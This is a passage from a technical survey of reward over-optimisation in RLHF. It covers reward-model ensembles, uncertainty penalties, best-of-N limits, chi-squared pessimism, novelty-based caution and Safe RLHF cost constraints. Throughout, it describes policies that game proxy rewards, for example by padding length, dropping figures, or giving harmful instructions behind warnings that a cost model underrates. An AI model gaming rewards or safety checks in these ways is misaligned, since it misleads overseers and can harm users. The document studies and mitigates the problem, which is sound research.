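With best-of-N and the largest reward models, the chosen summaries beat those of the starting policy at these rates, according to a still larger reward model:

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five, different pretraining | 90.0% |

Repeating only the fine-tuning gave less than half of the available gain, but few organisations can afford to pretrain a large model five times.

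The choice of aggregation rule mattered less than in the earlier study. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. This may be partly because Eisenstein and colleagues sampled at most 64 responses per prompt, and the advantage of pessimistic rules should grow with the optimisation pressure on the reward model.

In reinforcement learning, the larger model's scores fell most clearly during optimisation against single reward models. They also often fell for ensembles whose members shared pretraining, but for ensembles whose members had different pretraining, they fell only at the smallest size. However, the larger model had been trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, and evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those comparisons, showed more over-optimisation.

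### Errors the whole ensemble shared

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at what the optimised policies actually wrote, and found five habits that the ensemble failed to prevent:

- Answers from the assistant turned into lists. About 8% of the responses in the preference data had the format, whether annotators had preferred or rejected them. After training, about half of the policy's answers did.
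- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. Annotators had preferred slightly longer summaries, but nothing like this long.
- The longest passage copied from the post into the summary also doubled.
- Summaries of news articles became very short when the reward was for factual consistency.
- Those news summaries also dropped numbers. A summary without figures can't get a figure wrong.

Every ensemble member rewarded these habits, including members with different pretraining. The researchers think this happened because ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

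A small example shows how this makes the minimum fail. Suppose that longer summaries were slightly better in the data, and five models learn to add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for each extra sentence. Their scores spread apart as the summary grows, so the ensemble does show some uncertainty. But the minimum still rises by 0.8 points per sentence, without limit. The variance rule with λ = 0.5 gives L − 0.01L² for L extra sentences, which starts to fall only after 50 extra sentences. If all five models had learned 1.0, the penalised score would never fall.

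### One formula behind the three rules

The three rules began as heuristics. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three from one expression. It replaces the single score for each response with a distribution p of plausible rewards. For an ensemble, p gives each model's score equal probability.

Now imagine an adversary who may swap p for a gloomier distribution Q, but pays β for every nat of KL divergence between Q and p. The adversary looks for the lowest value of

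(average reward under Q) + β · KL(Q ‖ p)

This is the KL-penalised training problem turned upside down, and its solution has the same form: Q is proportional to p · exp(−r/β), which shifts probability towards low rewards. Putting this Q back into the expression gives the pessimistic reward

r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

where E is the average over p. If β is very large, the adversary can't afford to move, and r̃ is the mean. As β approaches zero, moving costs nothing, so all the probability goes to the lowest score and r̃ becomes the minimum. In between, one can expand the formula as a series:

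r̃ = mean − variance/(2β) + (terms for skewness and higher moments)

Stopping after two terms gives the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). If p is a normal distribution, the remaining terms are zero and the rule is exact.

For the scores 2, 2 and −1 with β = 1, the average of exp(−r) is (0.135 + 0.135 + 2.718)/3 = 0.996, so r̃ is about 0.004. The adversary puts 91% of the probability on the dissenting model. Other values of β give:

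| β | Full formula | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | −0.73 | −3.00 |
| 0.01 | −0.99 | −99.00 |

The two columns agree when β is large, but when β is small, the variance rule gives a score far below −1, the lowest score that any model gave. It is then more pessimistic than the worst case it is supposed to approximate.

As a simplification, Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same β for the adversary as for the policy's KL penalty, which would remove the need to tune λ. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiments. Coste and colleagues' KL coefficient of 0.01 would imply λ = 50, but they used λ = 0.1, 500 times smaller, when they tracked disagreement. Hahami and colleagues concede that a tuned λ may be compensating for ensembles whose spread doesn't match their real uncertainty. They also point out that five models give a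 poor estimate of the spread. Even for normally distributed scores, the typical error in a variance estimated from five models is about 71% of the true value.

The formula shows how much pessimism each rule involves, but not that anyone ought to be pessimistic. The same paper starts from a different assumption and derives the opposite formula, β log E[exp(r/β)], which raises the reward when models disagree. Someone who trusts p and cares only about expected reward should use the mean, for the reasons given earlier about the posterior mean.

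Suppose instead that the three models share an error and all give a bad response a score of 2. The mean and minimum are both 2, and the variance is zero. The full formula gives −β log exp(−2/β), which is 2 for every β. The adversary can move probability only among the scores the models gave, so no amount of pessimism lowers the estimate when those scores are all the same.

### Disagreement and common bias

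Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, turn this into a general result. In the simplest version of their model, the score from model j is

score = quality + c + uⱼ

where c is an error that all J models share on that response, and uⱼ is an error peculiar to model j. If these errors are independent and average zero, then

variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

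average disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

The shared error c doesn't appear in the second line. Adding models reduces the contribution of u but not that of c. The ensemble's mean can therefore be badly wrong even when the models agree closely, or accurate even when they disagree a lot.

No statistic calculated from an ensemble's scores alone can detect an error that all the models share. Three reward models would each give a response a score of 2 if it were worth 2 and they were right, but also if it were worth −3 and they all overrated it by 5.

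J models reduce the error as much as J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones would, where ρ is the average correlation between the models' errors. Afrin and Shihab estimate that four real reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.8. The estimate is shaky because they had to use another learned model in place of true quality. If that model's errors are unrelated to those of the four reward models, they look like errors shared by all four, and the true figure is higher than 1.5. If it shares the four models' errors, those errors cancel out and the true figure is lower.

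They also compared the rules on school mathematics problems, where correctness is easy to check. For each problem, five reward models scored 32 answers from a small language model, and each rule used the scores to choose one. On 120 test problems, choosing by the mean score gave 12 correct answers, while the minimum and the variance rule gave 13 each. The best single reward model, chosen beforehand on other problems, gave 9. Averaged over all possible choices of model, using five rather than one raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points. The language model rarely solved a problem, so the test was unlikely to distinguish the pessimistic rules from the mean, but it does support using more than one reward model.

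Different model families might be expected to share fewer errors than different seeds. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* tested this in 2026 by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with a reward averaged over four evaluators, namely the Qwen model itself and models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. In this experiment, accuracy improved at first. Then the average reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The evaluators were language models asked whether an answer was right, not reward models fitted to human comparisons, and the experiment used only the mean, so a policy may have needed to fool just some of them. (*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), which a later section covers, describes a policy exploiting an ensemble of three reward models.)

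*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) still gives a reason to expect averaging to help. It bounds the difference in expected reward between two optimised policies by the distance between the reward functions they optimised, measured on the starting model's responses. The guarantee therefore improves as the averaged reward gets closer to the true reward. But averaging gets closer only by cancelling errors, so it doesn't remove errors that the reward models share.

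Detecting a shared error requires evidence from outside the ensemble. Afrin and Shihab propose comparing the ensemble with two other measures of quality whose errors are unrelated, such as an exact checker and a separate judge. Such measures are difficult to find where they are most needed. Two reward models they held out for this purpose had a rank correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems, but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Even on the mathematics problems, where an exact checker was available, their 80 pairs of answers were too few to give a useful bound, and they estimate that they would need about 100,000.

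### A cheaper estimate from one model

Ensembles are also expensive, since every response needs a score from every model. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, get an estimate of uncertainty from a single reward model. They take the list of numbers e(x, y) that the network produces just before its final scoring step, and compute

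uncertainty = b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e), where M = κI + Σ e eᵀ

The sum runs over every response in the preference data, I is the identity matrix, κ is a small constant that keeps M invertible, and b sets the level of confidence. The uncertainty is small for a response whose features are similar to those of many responses in the data. If M is 10,000 in one direction and 1 in another, a feature vector of unit length has 100 times as much uncertainty in the second direction as in the first. Developers can compute M⁻¹ once and reuse it throughout training.

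This is close to Zhu and colleagues' ellipsoid, applied to a network's learned features. The accompanying method, AdvPO, likewise applies the worst case to the policy as a whole rather than to each response. The theorem behind it assumes an infinitely wide network and includes an extra constant error, which AdvPO omits.

In a test with a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter proxy, the uncertainty estimate rose as the proxy and gold scores diverged. The disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models, which together take up roughly the same memory, tracked this gap less well. On Reddit summaries, the disagreement didn't rise steadily, even with five such models.

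Zhang, Ton and colleagues then trained policies on human preferences and had GPT-4 and human annotators compare their outputs. With the same kind of per-response penalty, the policy using the lightweight estimate won 64% of comparisons on summaries against the policy using the ensemble, and lost 26%. On dialogue, it won 39.5% and lost 31%. The smaller models in the ensemble may explain this advantage as much as the measure of uncertainty does. AdvPO won 75% of comparisons on summaries against ordinary reinforcement learning and lost 18%, but much of that advantage came from the good reference summaries it uses as a baseline. Against ordinary reinforcement learning with the same reference summaries, it won 55% and lost 39%.

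The low-compute estimate avoids one weakness of ensembles. It measures distance from the data, so it can flag an extremely long summary even if every model would score it highly, provided the features capture length. Eisenstein and colleagues had called for such methods.

It is still vulnerable to common bias, however. M depends only on which responses appear in the data, so reversing every label would leave it unchanged as long as the features stayed the same. If annotators consistently favoured flattery, a flattering answer would resemble the data and get a low uncertainty. M can also hide gaps in the evidence that Zhu and colleagues' matrix would reveal, because theirs uses the difference between the two responses. If every comparison pairs two long answers of the same length, long answers get a low uncertainty under M, though the votes don't show whether length is good.

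The network's features are a further problem. If it represents a correct answer and a confident wrong one in almost the same way, both get the same uncertainty. Eisenstein and colleagues made this objection to analytic uncertainty sets in general, because these sets account for the limited number of comparisons but not for flaws in what the network learned during pretraining.

A more recent method, proposed in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026), calculates how far the weights of the final scoring step would have to move before a response that scores above its group's average fell below it, or the reverse. Responses that a small change would flip then have less influence on training. The method needs neither several reward models nor the original comparisons, which AdvPO requires and outside developers often can't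 get. In tests with a gold model, it beat both AdvPO and an ensemble with the variance rule in most settings. But it too varies only the final step, so an error in the features can give a bad response a high score that the method treats as secure.

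## Choosing the best of many samples

Ensembles require several reward models, and feature-based estimates require access to a reward model's internals. Huang and colleagues study a setting that requires neither. A system draws responses from the reference policy, looks up each one's probability and proxy score, and returns one response to the user, without training anything. Their main assumption about the reward model is that its mean squared error on the reference policy's own responses is at most ε². All rewards below lie between 0 and 1.

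### Why more samples can make the choice worse

As the first section showed, a small average error can hide a large error on a rare response. Suppose that one kind of response makes up a fraction 1/N of what π0 produces, and that r̂ overrates it by b while scoring everything else correctly. The mean squared error is then b²/N, so b can be as large as

√(N · ε²)

without pushing the mean squared error above ε². The chance that at least one of N samples is of this kind is 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 63% for large N. With N = 100 and ε = 0.05, r̂ can overrate the response by 0.5, which is half the scale.

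For example, suppose 99% of π0's responses are worth 0.8 and score 0.8. The other 1% are worth 0.4 but score 0.9.

| Samples, N | Chance of returning an overrated response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.76 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 0.40 |

The proxy score rises from 0.80 to 0.90 while the true reward halves. Heavy tails don't cause this, because every score stays between 0 and 1.

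The damage can't be much worse than in this example. For any policy π, the average overrating equals the average of (π/π0) · (r̂ − r*) over π0's responses. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product, and here it gives

average overrating under π ≤ √(C · ε²)

where C is the coverage measure from the first section. For best-of-N, C is at most N, so the average overrating is at most √(N · ε²). At N = 100, that limit is 0.5, and the average overrating in the example is 0.32.

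Huang and colleagues compare best-of-N with a good policy π* whose coverage is C*. Up to constant factors, best-of-N falls short of π* by at most

C* · log(1/ε) / N + √(N · ε²)

provided N is large enough compared with C*. The first term shrinks because more samples make it likelier that one of them is as good as a response from π*. The second grows because more samples also turn up rarer errors. The best compromise leaves a loss of roughly (C* · ε²)^(1/3), ignoring logarithms. The paper also proves that best-of-N can't improve on the resulting ε^(2/3) rate in general, however well developers choose N. Cutting the reward model's error to an eighth therefore cuts the guaranteed loss only to a quarter.

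The right N is also hard to find, because it can differ from prompt to prompt.

### A loss that no method can avoid

Better selection rules exist, but there is a limit to how good they can be. Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method, and any C* of at least 16 that some policy can reach, there is a case in which the method falls short of a policy with coverage at most C* by at least

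¼ · √(C* · ε²)

With C* = 100 and ε = 0.05, this is 0.125.

A simple case shows where the loss comes from. Suppose π0 produces 100 kinds of answer equally often, and r̂ scores them all 0.5. In fact 99 of them are worth 0.5 and the last is worth 1. The mean squared error is 0.0025, so ε is 0.05 as before, and a policy that always gives the best kind has a C of 100. Nothing in the samples, scores or probabilities indicates which kind is best. If each kind is equally likely to be the best, every method finds it 1% of the time and loses 0.495 on average.

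Pessimism can't help here because the error is an underestimate. A pessimistic rule can reject answers whose scores may be too high, but it can't identify good answers whose scores are too low. Drawing more samples doesn't help either. The limit falls only if the reward model becomes more accurate or the reference policy gives good answers more often.

The bound describes a worst case, and a particular reward model's errors may be easier to work around. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that mean squared error may be too crude a measure of a reward model's quality.

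### Measuring distance by coverage

The inequality for average overrating suggests penalising C itself. C is closely related to a standard measure of distance, the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π ‖ π0) = the average, over responses y drawn from π0, of (π(y | x)/π0(y | x) − 1)²

Under π0, the average ratio is 1 and the average squared ratio is C, so expanding the square gives χ² = C − 2 + 1 = C − 1.

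As the first section showed, KL divergence can stay small while C becomes very large. Moving 10% of a policy's probability to an event that has a probability of one in a million under π0 raises the KL divergence to only about 1.06 nats but raises C to about 10,000.

A chi-squared penalty turns out to be a form of pessimism. For every β > 0, √(C · ε²) is at most (β/2) · C + ε²/(2β), so

average true reward ≥ average proxy score − (β/2) · C − ε²/(2β)

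The last term is the same for every policy, so maximising the proxy score minus (β/2) · C maximises a guaranteed lower limit on true reward without constructing an uncertainty set. With β = ε/√C*, the resulting policy loses at most 2√(C* · ε²) relative to π*, which is eight times the unavoidable loss. For ε = 0.05, this bound is 0.2 when C* = 4 and 1 when C* = 100. A loss of 1 is the whole scale, so in the second case the bound guarantees nothing.

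The best policy under this penalty is

π(y | x) = π0(y | x) · max(0, (r̂(x, y) − τ)/β)

where the threshold τ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The probability of a response rises in a straight line with its score, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. Suppose that ordinary responses score 0, a one-in-a-million response scores 1 by mistake, and β = 0.05. The KL-penalised policy gives the faulty response 99.8% of the time. The chi-squared version makes it about 21 times as likely as before, so it still appears only 21 times in a million.

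A stronger KL penalty would also help in this example. With β = 0.1, the faulty response appears about 2% of the time. But a penalty that strong also limits real improvements, and on some problems no value of β gives the KL penalty the same guarantee.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025) reach a similar recommendation from a different starting point in *Correlated Proxies*. They define reward hacking as what happens when a proxy correlates with true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, but optimising it leaves true reward lower than the reference policy's. For single responses, with correlation ρ and gains measured in standard deviations, their bound amounts to

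true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · (C − 1))) / ρ

If ρ = 0.8 and scores are normally distributed, best-of-10 has a proxy gain of 1.54 and a C of 5.3, so the true gain is at least 0.37. Best-of-100 has a proxy gain of 2.5 and a deduction of 4.2, so the bound no longer guarantees any improvement. Quality could still rise or fall, since a high correlation is compatible with both. For agents that take many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the divergence to the situations and actions a policy produces, because small changes in individual actions can lead to very different situations.

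### The penalty in training

Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add a chi-squared penalty to DPO. Where DPO's implicit reward is a multiple of log(π/π0), their method, χPO, uses the same multiple of

π/π0 + log(π/π0)

The new first term comes from the chi-squared penalty and the logarithm from the KL penalty. The logarithm is kept because a pure chi-squared penalty can give some responses zero probability, and their rewards could then not be recovered from the policy.

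Suppose that β = 0.05, that one response is as likely as it was under π0, and that the comparisons imply a second response is one point better. DPO makes the second response 485 million times as likely as it was under π0, or as close to that as probabilities allow. χPO makes it about 18 times as likely, so a few misleading comparisons push the policy much less towards rare responses. The paper proves a guarantee for χPO under single-policy coverage.

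For long responses, the ratio may be too sensitive to harmless changes in wording. If training makes each of 500 tokens 1% more likely, π/π0 for the whole response is about 145, while its logarithm is about 5. The guarantee also requires, as mentioned earlier, that the reference policy generated the logged responses.

### Rejecting samples at random

Huang and colleagues' 2025 method, InferenceTimePessimism, applies the chi-squared penalty without changing the model's weights. It works as follows:

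1. Draw N responses from π0 and score them with r̂.
2. Find the threshold τ at which the average of max(0, (r̂ − τ)/β) over these responses is 1. Sorting the scores makes this quick.
3. Give each response a weight of max(0, (r̂ − τ)/β). Responses that score below τ get a weight of zero.
4. Go through a fresh batch of samples one at a time, accepting each with a probability equal to its weight divided by (1 − τ)/β, the largest weight possible.
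5. Return the first accepted response. If none is accepted, return one more sample from π0.

The number of samples now affects only how accurately the procedure reproduces the chi-squared policy, and β sets the degree of caution. The method needs somewhat more than 1/β samples, while imitating the KL-penalised policy in the same way could take exp(1/β). For β = 0.05, the chi-squared policy needs a few dozen or a few hundred samples, and the KL-penalised policy could need about 485 million.

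In the earlier example, where r̂ gives 99% of responses a score of 0.8 and the other 1% a score of 0.9, β determines how often the method returns a 0.9 response:

| β | Share of 0.9 responses returned | True reward if they are worth 0.4 | True reward if they are worth 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 11% | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0.40 | 0.90 |

Once N is large enough, drawing more samples doesn't change these figures, so the method avoids the collapse seen with best-of-N. But when the high scores are right, the most cautious setting also loses almost all of the available gain, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell whether they are right.

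Developers therefore still have to choose β. The theorem's recommended value is ε/√C*, but ε and C* are usually unknown and vary between prompts. A set of prompts with known answers can help, as long as later prompts resemble them. Even with the guarantee, performance may fall as N grows if the method starts out better than its guaranteed level, though it won't fall below that level.

### Results with weak and strong reward models

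Huang and colleagues tested the method on about 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, 512 harder problems from MATH, and roughly 200 college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU. They generated about 20,000 responses to each prompt and repeatedly drew smaller samples from them. They used the same samples to find τ and to choose a response. When the method accepted none of the responses, they used best-of-N instead.

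This table gives the change in GSM8K accuracy, as a percentage of the starting model's accuracy, for the weakest of four reward models, OASST (1.4 billion parameters), and the strongest, ArmoRM (about 8 billion). Best-of-N and the pessimistic method each had a budget of 8,192 samples, and the pessimistic method used its best β.

| Starting model | OASST, pessimistic | OASST, best-of-N | ArmoRM, pessimistic | ArmoRM, best-of-N |
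|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | +0.9 | −5.6 | +12.4 | +13.1 |
| Phi-3-Small | +0.3 | −3.1 | +4.8 | +5.9 |
| Mistral-7B | +4.2 | −12.1 | +53.2 | +63.7 |
| Llama-3-3B | +5.2 | −4.4 | +29.7 | +30.5 |

The standard errors are between 0.8 and 2.0 points. With the weak reward model, pessimism turned a clear loss into a small gain or no change. With the strong one, best-of-N did at least as well as pessimism, and for Mistral-7B it scored about 10 points higher.

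The results on harder MATH problems were similar. With Mistral-7B and OASST, the pessimistic method gained 10% while best-of-N lost 20%, but with ArmoRM, best-of-N had the higher average. On MMLU, the standard errors were 5 to 11 points, too large to separate the methods in most cases. A smaller test on open-ended prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, was also inconclusive.

Choosing the best β while fixing N at 8,192 favours the pessimistic method. Huang and colleagues report that best-of-N performs about as well when N is also well chosen. They suggest this is because every answer is either right or wrong. If π0 is right with probability p, a policy that keeps only its correct answers makes each of them exactly 1/p times as likely. The average ratio, C, then equals the largest ratio, and in theory a well-tuned best-of-N is nearly optimal in that case. Pessimism's theoretical advantage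 should be clearer when quality is graded, as with the soundness of a whole proof, but these experiments don't test that.

For one GSM8K problem, ArmoRM scored a correct answer higher than every wrong answer. With enough samples, best-of-N would always get this problem right, and caution could only make it less likely to choose the best answer.

### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar responses

A chi-squared penalty depends on how likely a response is, regardless of whether the reward model has trouble judging it. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that this is too conservative. Block also worked on InferenceTimePessimism. Their alternative, which they call caution, deducts an estimate of novelty from each response's score and then chooses the highest result:

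r̂(x, y) − λ · ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

T is the list of numbers that the reward model produces at an intermediate layer, the tenth in the main experiments. P is a smaller network that learns to predict those numbers from the same text. It is trained on up to 5,000 ordinary, unlabelled responses from the language model. P should predict well on responses like those and badly on unfamiliar ones, so its error serves as a measure of novelty.

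The idea reverses random network distillation, an older reinforcement learning technique that predicts the output of a random network and rewards an agent for reaching states where the prediction fails. When Yu and colleagues used a random target here, accuracy with 512 samples was at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for a target taken from the reward model. Novelty evidently has to be measured on features that the reward model has learned to use.

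The largest versions of P predicted the features about twice as accurately as the small ones, but the system chose worse answers with them. P flags unfamiliar responses by failing to predict their features, so a version that can predict those features too will no longer flag those responses.

Yu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to write the answers and OASST to score them. They trained P only on GSM8K problems, then tested it on other GSM8K problems, the harder MATH-500 set and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N up to 512, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

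| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Low novelty only | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution raised accuracy at 512 samples by 9.6 percentage points. The paper highlights a 15.5% improvement, a relative figure that compares caution's best result with the reward model's accuracy at 512 samples. The paper also describes accuracy as rising steadily with the number of samples, but its table shows a fall of 1.5 points from the peak.

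Choosing the most familiar answer without using the reward score (the row for novelty alone) did almost as well as the combination on GSM8K and better on the other two tasks. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, the best weight was λ = 0.8, where 0 means using only the reward model and 1 means using only novelty. If the system mixes the two scores in those proportions after scaling each to the same spread, an answer needs four standard deviations of extra reward to make up for one of extra novelty. The results are therefore stronger evidence for avoiding unfamiliar answers than for correcting this reward model's scores.

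Some of the gain may come from formatting. The prompt required a final answer in a particular form, and correct answers in the wrong form could count as failures. In one example, the response that the reward model ranked first of 1,000 was wrong and lacked the required ending, and caution moved it to 996th. In another, caution moved a correct, properly formatted answer from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues say that most responses to easier problems contain the right answer, but some don't follow the format, and the novelty penalty filters these out. Many BIG-Bench Hard tasks are multiple-choice, so random guessing should score well over 1.7%, which suggests that many of the reward model's top-ranked responses there failed on format. Learning to avoid badly formatted answers is useful, but a simple format check would do the same with less computation.

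### When an unusual answer is good

Yu and colleagues prove that caution works in a simplified model where each response is a list of normally distributed features. True quality depends only on familiar features, which the reward model weighs correctly, but the reward model also gives weight to unfamiliar features that have nothing to do with quality. As the number of samples N grows, the quality of the best available response rises roughly as √(2 log N), while the loss from using caution stays below a constant, so for large N caution achieves nearly all of the available gain.

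In this model, best-of-N achieves a fixed share of that gain, which is 71% if the irrelevant features add as much variation to the score as real quality does. True quality still rises with N, as in the first section's example with independent normal noise. The theorem therefore explains why best-of-N might fall short of the best choice, but not why its answers would get worse.

More importantly, the model includes no answers that are good because of something unfamiliar in them. An original proof, an uncommon programming technique or a correct answer to a question that most of the samples get wrong may differ from the responses P has learned to predict. Caution would then lower their scores, as it does for answers that exploit the reward model. A larger λ reduces the influence of both the reward model's overrating of bad answers and its recognition of unusual good ones.

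Access to the reward model's features doesn't remove the limit of ¼√(C* · ε²). In the example with 100 kinds of answer, an unfamiliar kind might be the best or the worst, and the features don't indicate which. Caution improves on that worst case only when the reward model's errors are concentrated among unfamiliar responses.

The novelty penalty also misses familiar errors, as does the feature-based estimate in the previous section. If the language model often makes the same mistake in well-formatted solutions, P learns to predict their features, so those solutions have low novelty.

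## Learned cost models as limits on harm

Developers can use a learned score as a limit instead of a target, training the policy to maximise reward while keeping its estimated harm, ĉ, below a threshold. Unlike a policy trained to maximise a score, this policy gains nothing by pushing ĉ far below the threshold. But training still favours whichever way of meeting the limit earns the most reward, and that may be to give harmful answers whose harm ĉ underestimates.

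### A price for harm

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues published in 2023, introduced this design for language models. Annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so they could rank a thorough answer to "How to become a serial killer" as more helpful than another answer but also more harmful. Separating the two questions also raised agreement between annotators to 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

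Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have ĉ ≤ 0, but reinforcement learning can't easily enforce a condition on every response. They settled for a limit on the average:

maximise the average of r̂, subject to (average of ĉ) ≤ τ

The threshold τ was 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the other two. A limit on the average cost lets safe responses make up for harmful ones. For example, a policy that scores −3 on 95% of prompts and +20 on the rest averages −1.85, which meets a limit of 0.

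To enforce the limit, the algorithm trains the policy to maximise

(average of r̂) − λ · (average of ĉ − τ)

where the multiplier λ acts as a price for harm. It also adjusts λ during training:

ln λ(new) = ln λ + α · λ · (average of ĉ − τ)

Here α is a learning rate, and the average of ĉ comes from a moving record of recent responses. With λ = 1 and α = 0.04, an average two points above the threshold raises λ to about 1.08, and an average two points below lowers it to about 0.92.

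With ideal optimisation, some fixed weight on the cost would lead to the same policy as the adjustable multiplier, but developers would have to find that weight. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very high or low weights sacrificed one goal for the other, and even weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable multiplier in evaluations using GPT-4.

After three rounds, crowdworkers labelled 2.45% of the policy's responses to a set of evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 53.08% for the starting model. This is good evidence that training reduced harm and not just ĉ, because people judged the final responses. But the same team had labelled the training data, so both training and evaluation would miss any harm they tend to overlook. Dai and colleagues also collected new labels on the latest policy's responses and trained new cost models in every round,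 so the result doesn't show how long a single fixed cost model would have stayed reliable. The cost model's accuracy at telling safe responses from harmful ones was 95.6% in the first round, 84.5% in the second and 85.9% in the third. The later rounds included prompts that researchers had written to provoke harm, so the drop may be due to these prompts, the change in the policy, or both.

*BeaverTails* (2023), which describes a data set of safety labels, uses the cost model's own scores before and after training, rather than human judgements, to illustrate the effect of Safe RLHF. Later methods also build on ĉ. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) defines a response as safe if and only if its cost score is at most zero. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), an extension to prompts with images, updates the multiplier from a moving average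 of ĉ, as Safe RLHF does.

### Selection along the limit

In the objective above, underestimating a response's harm by one point has the same effect as overestimating its reward by λ points. Under a KL penalty, the earlier formula for the best policy becomes π0 · exp((r̂ − λĉ)/β), up to a normalising constant. With λ = 1 and β = 0.1, if ĉ underestimates a response's harm by half a point, that response becomes about 148 times as likely as it would be if ĉ were correct.

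A second source of selection operates even among responses with the same ĉ. For a dangerous request, the details that make an answer useful also tend to make it harmful. Suppose that helpfulness and true harm are both normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and have a correlation of 0.5, and that ĉ equals true harm plus an independent error with standard deviation 1. Among responses with ĉ = −1, expected true harm is −0.43 for those of average helpfulness and +0.43 for those three standard deviations more helpful than average. A policy that selects the most helpful responses with ĉ no greater than a limit of zero therefore tends to select ones whose true harm exceeds that limit.

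If helpfulness and harm were unrelated, choosing a response for its helpfulness would give no information about the error in the learned cost estimate ĉ. The problem should therefore be worse for dangerous requests, where the two are more strongly correlated, than for ordinary ones.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* gives an example of an answer that this selection could favour. Asked how to launder money through a business, a Safe RLHF policy replied that laundering is highly illegal and not recommended, then explained that it can involve moving money through a series of accounts. A cost model that gives too much weight to the warning would underestimate the harm of the instructions. The example doesn't show that this happened, because the paper doesn't report the answer's score under the cost model used in training.

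### Testing the policy before release

Safe RLHF has no final check that the policy meets the limit on new prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add one. Their method, HC-RLHF, belongs to the Seldonian framework, in which the user defines unsafe behaviour and chooses δ, the highest acceptable probability that the algorithm will return an unsafe system. It has four steps:

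1. Divide the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. Train a candidate policy under a stricter limit, (average of ĉ) + K · s ≤ τ, where s is the standard deviation of ĉ across responses.
3. Generate the candidate's responses to the n test prompts and calculate an upper bound, U = (average of ĉ) + t · s/√n.
4. Return the candidate if U ≤ τ. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

The number t comes from Student's t-distribution. For δ = 0.1 and thousands of test prompts, it is about 1.28.

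Training uses a stricter limit because it reuses the same prompts, which can make a candidate look safer than it is. Chittepu and colleagues set K to 4t/√B + 2t/√n, where B is the batch size. The value of t is slightly larger in the first term because B is small. With B = 128 and n = 4,000, K is about 0.50. If the costs have a standard deviation of 4, training must bring the average cost 2 points below the threshold, while the final test needs a margin of only 0.08.

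The training margin grows with the spread, so it also discourages rare, severe costs. The policy that scores −3 on 95% of prompts and +20 on the rest has a standard deviation of about 5. This brings its inflated cost to about 0.6, above the limit of zero, although the policy would still pass the final test.

According to the theorem, the probability that HC-RLHF returns a policy whose average ĉ exceeds τ is at most δ. The algorithm returns such a policy only if U lies below the true average of ĉ, and the t-test limits the probability of that to δ. Training finishes before the test begins, so the candidate can't have adapted to the test prompts. The theorem assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for thousands of prompts unless the costs include very rare extreme values. If the costs are bounded, replacing the t-test with Hoeffding's inequality removes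 this assumption.

The probability δ applies to the whole procedure, so it isn't the chance that a policy which passed is unsafe. If training always produced candidates just over the limit, about 10 in every 100 would pass at δ = 0.1, and all 10 would be unsafe. Developers who retrained until a candidate passed would have up to a 65% chance of accepting an unsafe policy within ten attempts, even with new test prompts each time.

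The theorem also counts "no solution found" as safe. Chittepu and colleagues note that developers might then go back to the base model, but that model hasn't passed the test either, and it could be more harmful than the rejected candidate.

### Thirty trials and five thresholds

To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with resampled training sets of 1,000 prompts, τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. All 30 candidate policies passed the safety test. They then measured each policy's average ĉ on a large held-out set, and none exceeded the limit.

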